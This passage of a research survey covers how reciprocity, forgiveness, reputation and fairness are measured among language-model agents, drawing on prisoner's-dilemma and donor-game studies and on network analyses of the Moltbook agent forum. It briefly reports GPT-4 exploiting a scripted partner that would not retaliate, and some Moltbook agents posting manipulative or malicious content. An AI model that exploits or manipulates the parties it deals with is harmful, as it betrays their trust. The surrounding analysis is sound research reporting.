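Researchers also define forgiveness differently. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, count a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round. B defected in the round after A's defection, so B scores 0. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) counts a player as forgiving if it cooperates after the partner has defected and then returned to cooperation. A returned to cooperation in round 5 and B cooperated in round 6, so B scores 1.

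Tit-for-tat always scores 0 on immediate forgiveness and 1 on forgiveness after the partner's return to cooperation, so whether a model that plays it counts as forgiving depends on the definition. Immediate forgiveness equals *q*, or 1 minus the retaliation rate, so a report that already gives either number doesn't need it. Forgiveness after the partner's return separately measures whether the agent stops retaliating once the partner cooperates again.

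Immediate forgiveness still affects how a conflict ends. If two agents play tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. In the record, A had the negative reciprocity contrast and started the conflict, but it also ended the conflict and prevented this alternation by cooperating in round 6, when tit-for-tat would have defected.

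*When Trust Collides* (2025), a study of people playing with language models, suggests a further measure, the effort an opponent makes to win forgiveness after a betrayal. A had to cooperate once while B was defecting, which earned A 0 points instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measures how often an agent cooperates again after both sides have defected, which never happens in the ten-round record. In its games, random errors can change an agent's intended move. For agents with one of the personas it tested, the probability of returning to cooperation rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. The paper attributes the increase to honest messages helping an agent tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. A low forgiveness score in a game without messages may therefore partly reflect a lack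 of information.

### Why the partner has to defect

An agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit-for-tat make the same moves until the partner defects. If A had cooperated in all ten rounds, B would have too under either rule, and *q* would be undefined. This is an identification problem, because several rules fit the same record and more rounds in which A cooperates would not show which one B follows.

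A single defection is also weak evidence of reciprocity. B defected once in the nine rounds from 2 to 10. A defection in a random round would have a one-in-nine chance of coming straight after A's, so B's perfect contrast could easily be luck.

Experimenters therefore vary the partner or make it defect by design. Fontana's team used partners that cooperated at random, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 across games of 100 rounds. These partners defect often and don't react to the agent, so they can influence the agent but it can't influence them. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 cooperated little unless the partner always did. But cooperating with a random partner can't change what it does next, so an agent trying to maximize its points should always defect, and it would then appear incapable of reciprocity.

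*Identifying Cooperative Personalities* uses a partner that always cooperates to measure unprovoked defection, one that always defects to measure willingness to be exploited, and one that chooses at random to measure retaliation and forgiveness.

The best-known test comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 8 each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the experimenters changed the order and labels of the options, the cover story and the length of the game. In the main prompt variations, joint cooperation stayed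 at or below 10%, except in two versions with payoffs in coins.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, and by either definition above it was. Yet constant defection also earned the most points, because the script never retaliated. After losing the first round, GPT-4 could earn 90 points by defecting and 72 by cooperating. When the experimenters told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. This suggests exploitation at least as much as revenge. GPT-4 did cooperate again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, so it was not always unforgiving. In games with 195 people, asking GPT-4 to predict the person's move before choosing its own led to slightly more mutual cooperation, though the people's scores did not change.

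### Rules that depend on the last round

The most direct way round the identification problem is to ask for the agent's response to every possible situation. This is practical if the rule depends only on the last round, because that round has just four possible outcomes. Together with the opening move, the probability of cooperating after each outcome defines what game theorists call a memory-one strategy. Some well-known examples are:

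| Rule | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | D | C | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. If all four outcomes are equally common, its reciprocity contrast is 0, even though the strategy responds strongly to the last outcome. This is because the contrast is based only on the partner's last move, so it doesn't capture responses that depend on both players' moves.

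In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each outcome to five models and asked for the next move, 50 times per outcome. They labelled the options L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o played grim, similar to what Akata and colleagues had found in GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4 played forgiver. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to win-stay, lose-shift, though it cooperated in only 21 of 50 trials after mutual defection. GPT-5 fell between that rule and forgiver. Llama 3.3 was the only model that sometimes cooperated immediately after being exploited, in 13 of 50 trials.

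If the four outcomes are equally common, Claude Sonnet 4 has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, while GPT-4o has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0. These values match the two imaginary agents described earlier, and both give a contrast of 0.5. GPT-4o would never cooperate again after a single defection, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate again as soon as both agents had defected. Pal and colleagues ran tournaments between the five models' rules under 15 sets of conditions, and Claude's rule won under 12 of them.

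In the same study, the models also played each other directly for ten rounds or more, without knowing when the game would end. All 15 pairings cooperated in every round, so these games alone could not show that the five models followed different rules.

Asking about invented histories, like using a questionnaire, involves no actual exchange, and the answers depend heavily on the prompt. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, which brings their contrast down to about 0. One round of history may also be too little. When Pal and colleagues described two rounds, Claude defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since, a pattern that no rule based on the last round alone can produce.

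### Equal scores, different conduct

Average scores hide even more than the contrast does. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) try to show the behavior behind the scores with *SODE* ("Social Dynamics Evaluation"), a set of tests that uses partners that respond. They tested five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and two were instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests.

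Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripts. The two generous scripts open with cooperation, always cooperate after the model has cooperated, and sometimes cooperate even after it has defected. The two extortionate scripts open with defection, always defect after the model has defected, and sometimes defect even after it has cooperated. Their probabilities ensure that, over a long game, the script's gain above the 1 point from mutual defection is 1.5 times the model's gain in the mild version and 3 times in the strong one.

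Jung and colleagues calculated regime discrimination, which is the model's cooperation rate with the generous scripts minus its rate with the extortionate ones. They also calculated the cooperation drop, which is the model's cooperation rate after both sides cooperated minus its rate after it cooperated and the script defected. In the ten-round record, the cooperation drop is 1 − 0 = 1 for B and 5/7 − 1 = −0.29 for A.

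| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

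Against generous scripts, reasoning models and instruction-tuned models both often scored close to the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns. Against extortionate scripts, the reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection, while the instruction-tuned models had more varied results. Llama even cooperated more after the script had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and see it as a weakness.

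Cooperating with the strong extortioner may not be a mistake if models are judged by their own points. The scripts' probabilities imply that a model that always cooperates with it earns about 1.9 points a round in a long game, while one that always defects earns 1, so retaliating lowers a model's score. As Jung and colleagues point out, people retaliate against extortion anyway. The test therefore measures how closely a model resembles a human reciprocator, but not how well it looks after its own interests.

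The reasoning models may not have been retaliating either. In its written reasoning, Qwen often estimated the chance that the script would cooperate, worked out the expected payoff for a single round, and chose to defect. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's regime discrimination rose to 0.80, close to the score of about 0.89 that tit-for-tat would get against these scripts. It rose mainly because Qwen cooperated more steadily with the generous scripts. The reminder was about Qwen's own total score, so the change suggests far-sighted self-interest more than a norm of repaying help.

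The contrast between the two types of model rests on only five models, and Olmo, a reasoning model, behaved much like Gemma. SODE also tests how models react to a stranger's reputation and how they cooperate in small groups. In the group test, five copies of a model played one another in anonymous ten-round matches. When the experimenters told two of the five to cooperate persistently, cooperation among the other three rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, barely changed for Olmo, and fell by 9 points for Gemma and about 12 for Llama. Qwen and DeepSeek were also the models that responded most to a partner's conduct in the two-agent games.

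### From GPT-4 to newer models

Early experiments suggested that language models returned harm more readily than help. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, adapted classic laboratory experiments for GPT-4 and found that it rewarded cooperative acts less often than people do but retaliated strongly against harmful ones. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had GPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. Without a persona, GPT-4 showed more trust and returned more than people did. But the chatbots' reactions to the other player's moves looked random, not like a stable trait. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that returns a lot regardless of what it receives is generous but not reciprocal. Each chatbot also played both roles in the trust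 games, which makes them a poor test of how it responds to someone else.

Pal and colleagues' results do not show such a bias against returning help. All five models they tested cooperated after mutual cooperation and differed mainly in how they responded after a defection.

Newer models fit the textbook rules less neatly. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,000 ten-round games in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 each played against copies of themselves. They compared every agent's moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Most of the games matched no single rule exactly. A trained classifier picked the nearest rule for those games, but 94.6% of its tit-for-tat labels went to agents whose moves fitted none of the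 four. A report that a model "plays tit-for-tat" may therefore mean only that tit-for-tat was the closest of the rules tested.

Han and colleagues also found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. An agent that tends to repeat its own moves can have a high reciprocity contrast without responding to its partner. For example, an agent might repeat its last move 90% of the time and ignore its partner. If the two players' moves matched in 90% of past rounds, with cooperation and defection equally common, the agent would cooperate after 82% of its partner's cooperative moves and 18% of its partner's defections, giving a contrast of 0.64.

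The remedy is to compare only rounds in which the agent itself had made the same move. SODE's cooperation drop does this for rounds in which the agent had cooperated, and a full analysis would also do it for rounds in which the agent had defected.

Experimenters also need to check that the model understood the game before they interpret any of these numbers as reciprocity. If a model mistakes the harmful option for the helpful one, its contrast and retaliation rate do not measure reciprocity in the intended game. Fontana's team asked about the rules, the payoffs and past moves, and mostly got 80% to 100% correct answers. In Han and colleagues' games, which used prison-style penalties instead of rewards, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. This happened at every penalty size, but the data do not show why.

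## Reciprocity through third parties and across networks

In the ten-round record, only B can respond when A defects in round 4. If a third agent, C, had seen that move, C could also have refused to help A, even though A had never harmed C. Helping or refusing a partner because of how that partner has treated others is called indirect reciprocity.

In generalized exchange, the return comes from a third party. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, each gives and receives help once, but nobody repays their own helper. Indirect reciprocity can sustain this circle, because an agent that stops giving gets a bad reputation and loses the help of others. A shared rule that everyone should give can also sustain it.

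An agent needs only a memory of its own dealings to practice direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, agent C bases its treatment of agent A on how A treated agent B, which C has to learn from a public record or a report that may be false. C also needs a norm for judging what it learns. If C refuses to help D because D always defects, observers who count every refusal as bad will think worse of C, and observers can excuse C only if they also know D's record. In generalized exchange without reputations, a giver knows nothing about whoever will eventually repay it, so it has to rely on others following a norm of giving.

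### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game, in which a donor chooses whether to give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. If two agents were each other's donors in the same round, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each would gain 2 if both gave and 0 if neither did, and an agent that gave without receiving would lose 1 while its partner gained 3. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that letting only one agent act, as the donor game does, removes direct reciprocity and leaves the question of how an observer should update the donor's reputation after a single action.

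In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple answer, the image score, which is the number of times an agent has cooperated minus the number of times it has defected. In the ten-round record, A's score is 8 − 2 = 6 and B's is 9 − 1 = 8. B's retaliation lowers its score as much as A's unprovoked defection lowers A's. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later identified eight norms that can maintain cooperation and also take the recipient's reputation into account.

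Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when a self-interested agent should give. In their version, agents alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. Suppose everyone helps agents with a clean record and refuses the rest. A donor that gives pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round. If *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, that benefit is worth *γb* today. A donor that refuses saves *c* but gets no more help. Giving therefore pays if *γb* ≥ *c*, or

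*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*,

which is 1/3 in the example above.

This holds only if the game has no known end. Otherwise cooperation unravels backward from the last round, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. News of a refusal must also spread, because if no one but the donor and the recipient sees what the donor did, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse. Finally, the norm must let a donor refuse a defector without spoiling its own record. Otherwise, by the same calculation, a donor that met a defector would do better to help it, and defectors would keep receiving help.

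### Experiments with reputation and gossip

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early study of how language models play the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) followed successive generations of agents that could see their peers' recent behavior. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably became cooperative, especially when agents could spend resources to punish others. GPT-4o groups ended in mutual defection, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups became only slightly more cooperative. Every group used a single model, so the results do not cover mixed groups. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the game had a fixed length, which gave self-interested agents no reason to cooperate.

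Their own experiment used eight models, most of them newer, and told each agent to pursue its own long-term payoff. In one condition, only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also sent everyone a message about it, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors gave when the game had no known end.

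| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Each figure averages five runs in which an agent made only four decisions as donor, and the standard errors for the last three models with gossip are between 0.16 and 0.24. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but gossip made a large difference to all eight models.

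As in two-agent games, if agents always cooperate, researchers cannot tell whether the agents are rewarding good conduct or would help anyone. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an agent that never gave, and the others gave to it less often as they encountered it more.

The agents seem to have given mainly to protect their reputations, as one would expect from their instructions. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip. In the game with no known end, they gave more when future payoffs counted for more. Some chat models kept giving when it no longer benefited them.

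The messages also helped the agents agree on a norm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which digit meant good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they had with gossip.

SODE also tests how models react to reputation, but reputation may not be the most effective remedy for defection. *CoopEval* compared it with repeated play, mediators that choose on the players' behalf, and contracts that attach payments to outcomes. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models.

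Models also differ in the norms they apply as judges. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) derived a norm from each model's judgements of donors and then simulated a population that followed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and other early or small models stayed close to image scoring. Most model families were moving towards simple standing, which excuses a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, and this improved cooperation when reputations were public. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation under public reputations but the least under private ones, while norms close to image scoring produced moderate cooperation in both cases. Norms that depend on the recipient's reputation are fragile when opinions are private, because observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

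### Counting returned ties

In a large online community, nobody sets *b* and *c*, so researchers count ties instead. Network reciprocity is the share of directed ties that the other side returns. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* has a tie to agent *j*, for example because *i* commented on *j*'s post, and 0 otherwise. Then

*r* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢⱼ,

where both sums run over all ordered pairs of different agents. Suppose a network has ten ties and two of its pairs are mutual. Each mutual pair contains two ties, so *r* = 4/10.

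Some ties would come back by accident. If *n* agents have *m* ties, the density *d* = *m*/(*n*(*n* − 1)) is the share of possible ties that exist. In a network with randomly placed ties, it is also roughly the chance that any given tie has a counterpart in the other direction. The corrected value is

*ρ* = (*r* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

*ρ* is 0 when ties are returned as often as chance predicts, negative when they are returned less often than that, and 1 when every tie is returned. If the ten ties connect 6 agents, the density is 10/30 and *ρ* = 0.1. If they connect 11 agents, the density is 10/110 and *ρ* = 0.34, so the same 40% return rate is much stronger evidence of reciprocity in the larger group.

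### Returned ties on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people can officially only watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used a snapshot taken on 2 February, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) have the longest records.

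| Study | Dates in 2026 | Agents | What counts as a tie | Ties returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | A reply to any post or comment by the other agent | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | Snapshot, 2 February | 17,417 | A reply to the other agent's comment, or a comment on its post | Mutual patterns rarer than in null models |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 14,067 | A comment directly on the other agent's post | 0.95% |
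| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | A comment (mutual commenting counts as a return) | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | An interaction directed at the other agent | 3.3% |

All of these percentages are below the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites for some human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure is for follows, which take one click and last, whereas a tie on Moltbook usually takes a comment. None of the five studies measured reciprocity on a human forum in the same way.

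The gap between Holtz's 19.7% and Price and colleagues' 0.95% probably comes from how they built their networks. When an author answers a comment on its own post, Holtz counts the answer as a returned tie. Price and colleagues' data include only comments made directly on posts, so these answers are missing. Holtz's data contain roughly 8,000 replies to comments and 6,900 mutual pairs, so authors' answers could account for many of those pairs.

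Price and colleagues' data also include at most 100 comments per post. They have 3,040 comments from 30 January, while Holtz has about 57,600 from the same day. If a crawl captures each tie with probability *p* and the true reciprocity is *r*, the measured reciprocity will be only *p* × *r*, because the crawl must also capture the tie in the other direction. With *p* at about 5%, Holtz's 19.7% would fall to about 1%, and Price and colleagues found 0.71% for that day. This calculation is rough because the missing comments were not a random selection, but the two studies may well describe much the same behaviour.

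Even the low reciprocity figures are higher than chance would predict. The density was 0.0020 in Holtz's network and 0.00055 in Price and colleagues', and correcting for it gives reciprocity values of 0.195 and 0.009. Compared with a random network of the same density, ties were reciprocated about 100 times as often in Holtz's network and 17 times as often in Price and colleagues'.

Random placement is an easy baseline to exceed, however, when a few agents write many of the comments and a few authors receive many of them. Hou and Ji used a stricter null model, which reshuffles the ties but keeps each agent's number of incoming and outgoing ties. Groups of three agents with mutual ties were generally rarer on Moltbook than in the reshuffled networks. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that clustering, the tendency of ties to form triangles, was higher than in the null model. They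 counted the groups of three in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which may explain the mismatch.

### Votes as a return from the crowd

An agent that contributes to a forum may get votes from the crowd in return. This would be generalized exchange, which network reciprocity cannot detect. If A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, *r* is 0. Feng and colleagues could therefore find both that few agents commented on each other and that agents "respond strongly to social rewards", their other main finding. The first finding concerns comments between pairs, while the second concerns each agent's posts and the votes those posts received.

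The evidence that agents respond to rewards is weak, though. For each agent, Feng and colleagues took the post with the most upvotes and calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after it. They read a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had stimulated posting. The average share fell from about 60% among agents with the most karma, the platform's running score of approval, to about 35% in the middle of the ranking. But if votes had no effect and the top post fell at a random place among an agent's *n* posts, the expected share would be (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is 45% for ten posts and 33% for three. So even if votes had no effect, the share would fall with karma if agents with less karma had also posted less.

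Shares above 50% could arise because early posts attracted more votes. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of posting agents received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no response to votes among agents. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of, for example, ten, and checked whether each block moved towards the best-rated posts of the previous one and away from the worst-rated. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes as a control. Agents' posts also became no more like the posts they had commented on than like random posts from the same day.

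Li and colleagues examined what agents wrote, while the 60% and 35% figures measure how much they posted, so votes may still affect how much agents post. Feng and colleagues did find a change in content. After their most popular post, 71% of the agents they examined wrote posts less similar to their self-descriptions. But Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted from their self-descriptions during their first week, regardless of the votes they got.

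### Norms on Moltbook

The studies also seem to disagree about norms. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group showed a norm. The model identified at least one clear norm in 130 of the 189 communities with 100 or more posts. But repeated posts do not necessarily reflect a norm. Standardised posts from one token-trading scheme made up 57.2% of all posts in the data, and a script could produce them without any shared expectation about how to behave.

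Complaints are better evidence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of them complained about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Agents had cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Both accounts can be true, since some agents objected in words but hardly any downvoted. But 305 complaints are few among more than a million posts, and neither study tested whether a complaint changed anyone's behaviour.

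### Why so few ties came back

The low reciprocity on Moltbook has possible explanations other than an absence of social exchange among its agents. One is that people's instructions produced the pattern. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that regularly fetches a checklist from the platform and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of the platform's instruction files and found no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never took part in the discussion.

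Rule changes could have large effects. After the platform limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. But after the checklist made replying the first priority, the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only four days after that change, which is too short a period to tell whether the missing step mattered.

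Owners also choose their agents' goals and personalities, so Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI. Neither Holtz nor Price and colleagues could verify that agents had written all the content.

Lack of memory is another possible explanation, because an agent cannot repay a comment if it has no record of who wrote it. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that the agents have no persistent memory across sessions, while Li and colleagues list agent-level memory among Moltbook's features. Neither study checked what individual agents had stored about one another. If the agents kept no such records, a low *r* would reflect their software and be little evidence of how the underlying models treat a partner they remember.

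Many agents also stopped acting before they could return anything. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent's first and last action was 2.48 minutes, and 46.3% of agents acted only once. A longer study does not solve this problem, since Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the platform for 40 days and 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped more than two days before the end. A fairer measure of reciprocity would count only ties whose receiver remained active afterwards.

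A comment may not benefit the agent that receives it. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they replied to. In Homans's terms, an exchange requires each party to find the other's behaviour rewarding, so an agent that ignores spam has not failed to reciprocate.

To separate some of these explanations, researchers could leave useful comments on randomly chosen agents' posts and check whether those agents later comment on the researchers' posts more often than other agents do. The difference would be a network version of the reciprocity contrast. If it appeared only when the agents' prompts included a record of who had commented, that would suggest the agents fail to return ties because they lack memory. If it stayed at zero even with the record, that would be better evidence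 that the agents do not reciprocate.

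## Distributive fairness

Distributive fairness concerns how agents divide the gains from their exchange. Agents that return every favour can still divide them unequally. Xie and colleagues, who include distributive fairness among their six constructs, use the term as Homans did, to mean rewards in proportion to contributions. Most experiments on language-model agents instead measure how equal the payoffs are, which is easier because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a contribution. But payoffs can be equal even when contributions are unequal, or because every agent has lost.

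### Equality, equity and need

Under equality, everyone gets the same. Under equity, each party's reward is proportional to its contribution. Under need, those who require more get more.

Homans called equity "distributive justice." In his 1958 essay he described two groups of clerks in an accounting office. The ledger clerks had more responsibility than the cash posters but were paid the same, and they resented it. A few dollars more would have satisfied them, as a sign that their job was more important.

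The psychologist J. Stacy Adams turned the idea into an equation in *Inequity in Social Exchange* (1965). If *O* stands for what a person gets out of an exchange and *I* for what they put in, the exchange between A and B is equitable when

*O*(A) / *I*(A) = *O*(B) / *I*(B).

Adams thought that people dislike a difference in either direction, though they tolerate being overpaid more readily than being underpaid. They may respond by working less, asking for more, leaving, or changing their minds about what the inputs were worth. The two sides may also disagree about which inputs count, and an experimenter who applies the equation to AI agents has to decide this for them.

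Suppose three agents have 12 hours of computing time to share, and each takes 4.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Hours needed for next job | Equal shares | Shares by contribution | Shares by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The split is fair by the standard of equality. X gets 2 hours too few and Z gets 2 too many by the standard of equity, and the reverse is true by the standard of need.

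In the ten-round record, equality and equity imply the same division until the last move, if each cooperative move counts as one unit of contribution. After round 9, A and B have each cooperated eight times and earned 26 points. A then defects and finishes with 31 points for eight cooperative moves, while B has 26 for nine. An equal division of the 57 points would give B 28.5, which is 2.5 more than it earned. A division proportional to cooperative moves would give B 30.2, or 4.2 more than it earned.

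### Fair procedures and fair treatment

A fair procedure can lead to an unequal outcome. If two agents toss a coin for a prize of 10, one ends up with nothing, although both had the same chance. If one agent instead imposes a split of 5 each, the outcome is equal, but the other agent had no say in it.

Organisational psychologists add interactional fairness, which concerns how people treat one another when they make and explain decisions. It consists of interpersonal fairness (respect) and informational fairness (honest and adequate explanations). Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether interactional fairness affects bargaining between two GPT-4 agents. Agent A proposed a split of ten tokens. Agent B rated the proposal from 1 to 5 for respect and for explanation, then accepted or rejected it. The experiment varied A's tone (respectful or dismissive),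 A's justification (clear or vague), the split (5–5, 6–4 or 7–3 in A's favour) and the setting (collaborative or competitive). Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for a total of 120 negotiations.

In the collaborative setting, B mostly accepted equal splits however A presented them. It accepted 6–4 splits mainly when A was both respectful and clear, and it rejected nearly all 7–3 splits. B also rejected some equal splits because of their tone, including one in which A dictated the terms and kept the most important work for itself. Binkyte fitted a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, to B's choices in each setting. In the collaborative setting, the size of the split accounted for 70% of the importance and respect for the other 30%. In the competitive setting, the size of the split accounted for 67% and explanation for the other 33%.

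The instructions may have produced much of this. B was instructed to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was, so an obedient agent would have taken both into account. The example prompt for the competitive setting also included the statement that each side's pursuit of gain "has to be properly justified", which could by itself explain why explanations mattered more there. To test whether tone affects a language model without these hints, an experimenter would have to ask B only whether it accepts. Binkyte treats fairness as a property of the agents' communication and does not suggest that B felt insulted.

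### Measuring how equal payoffs are

The most common indicator is the Gini coefficient. For *n* agents with payoffs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the result by the size of the group and its total payoff. Two simpler indicators are the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs and the deviation from an equal split,

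*D* = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x̄*| / (2 Σᵢ *x*ᵢ),

where *x̄* is the average payoff. *D* is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal.

After round 9 of the ten-round record, all three indicators are 0, despite a betrayal and a retaliation. A's defection in round 10 raises the gap to 5 and the Gini coefficient to 10 / (4 × 57) = 0.044. *D* is also 0.044, because A would have to hand over 2.5 of the 57 points. *G* and *D* are always equal when a group has only two levels of payoff, but with payoffs of 10, 20 and 30, *G* is 0.222 and *D* is 0.167.

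The gap between the highest and lowest payoffs leaves out everyone in between, and it doubles if all payoffs double. The Gini coefficient does not change when payoffs double, but it falls when everyone receives the same bonus. Adding 100 points to each total in the record would reduce the coefficient from 0.044 to 0.010. Such a bonus does not affect which move earns more, so two experimenters could run strategically identical games and report very different Gini coefficients.

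The public goods game, in which five agents can each put up to 10 units into a common pool, shows why the coefficient should be reported alongside other numbers. In the third row of the table, the rules change so that the pool goes only to those who contributed.

| Case | Payoffs | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute 10 | 16 each | 80 | 0 |
| Four contribute 10, one contributes nothing | 12.8 four times, 22.8 once | 74 | 0.108 |
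| The same, with the pool shared by contribution | 16 four times, 10 once | 74 | 0.065 |
| Nobody contributes | 10 each | 50 | 0 |

Universal contribution and universal free-riding both have a Gini coefficient of 0. If four of five free-riders begin to contribute, all five become better off, yet the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.108. The third case is also unequal, although it meets the standard of equity. A difference in Gini coefficients between two groups is therefore hard to interpret without the total payoff, which distinguishes universal contribution from universal free-riding, and the individual contributions, which show who took advantage of whom.

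The coefficient's maximum also depends on group size. Inequality is greatest when one agent has everything. That agent then differs from each of the other *n* − 1 by the whole total, so the coefficient is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.8 for five and 0.975 for forty. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) puts groups of different sizes on the same scale. With this correction, the coefficient is 0.088 for the ten-round record and 0.135 for the group with one free-rider. The group with the free-rider is therefore about 1.5 times as unequal, compared with 2.5 times before the correction.

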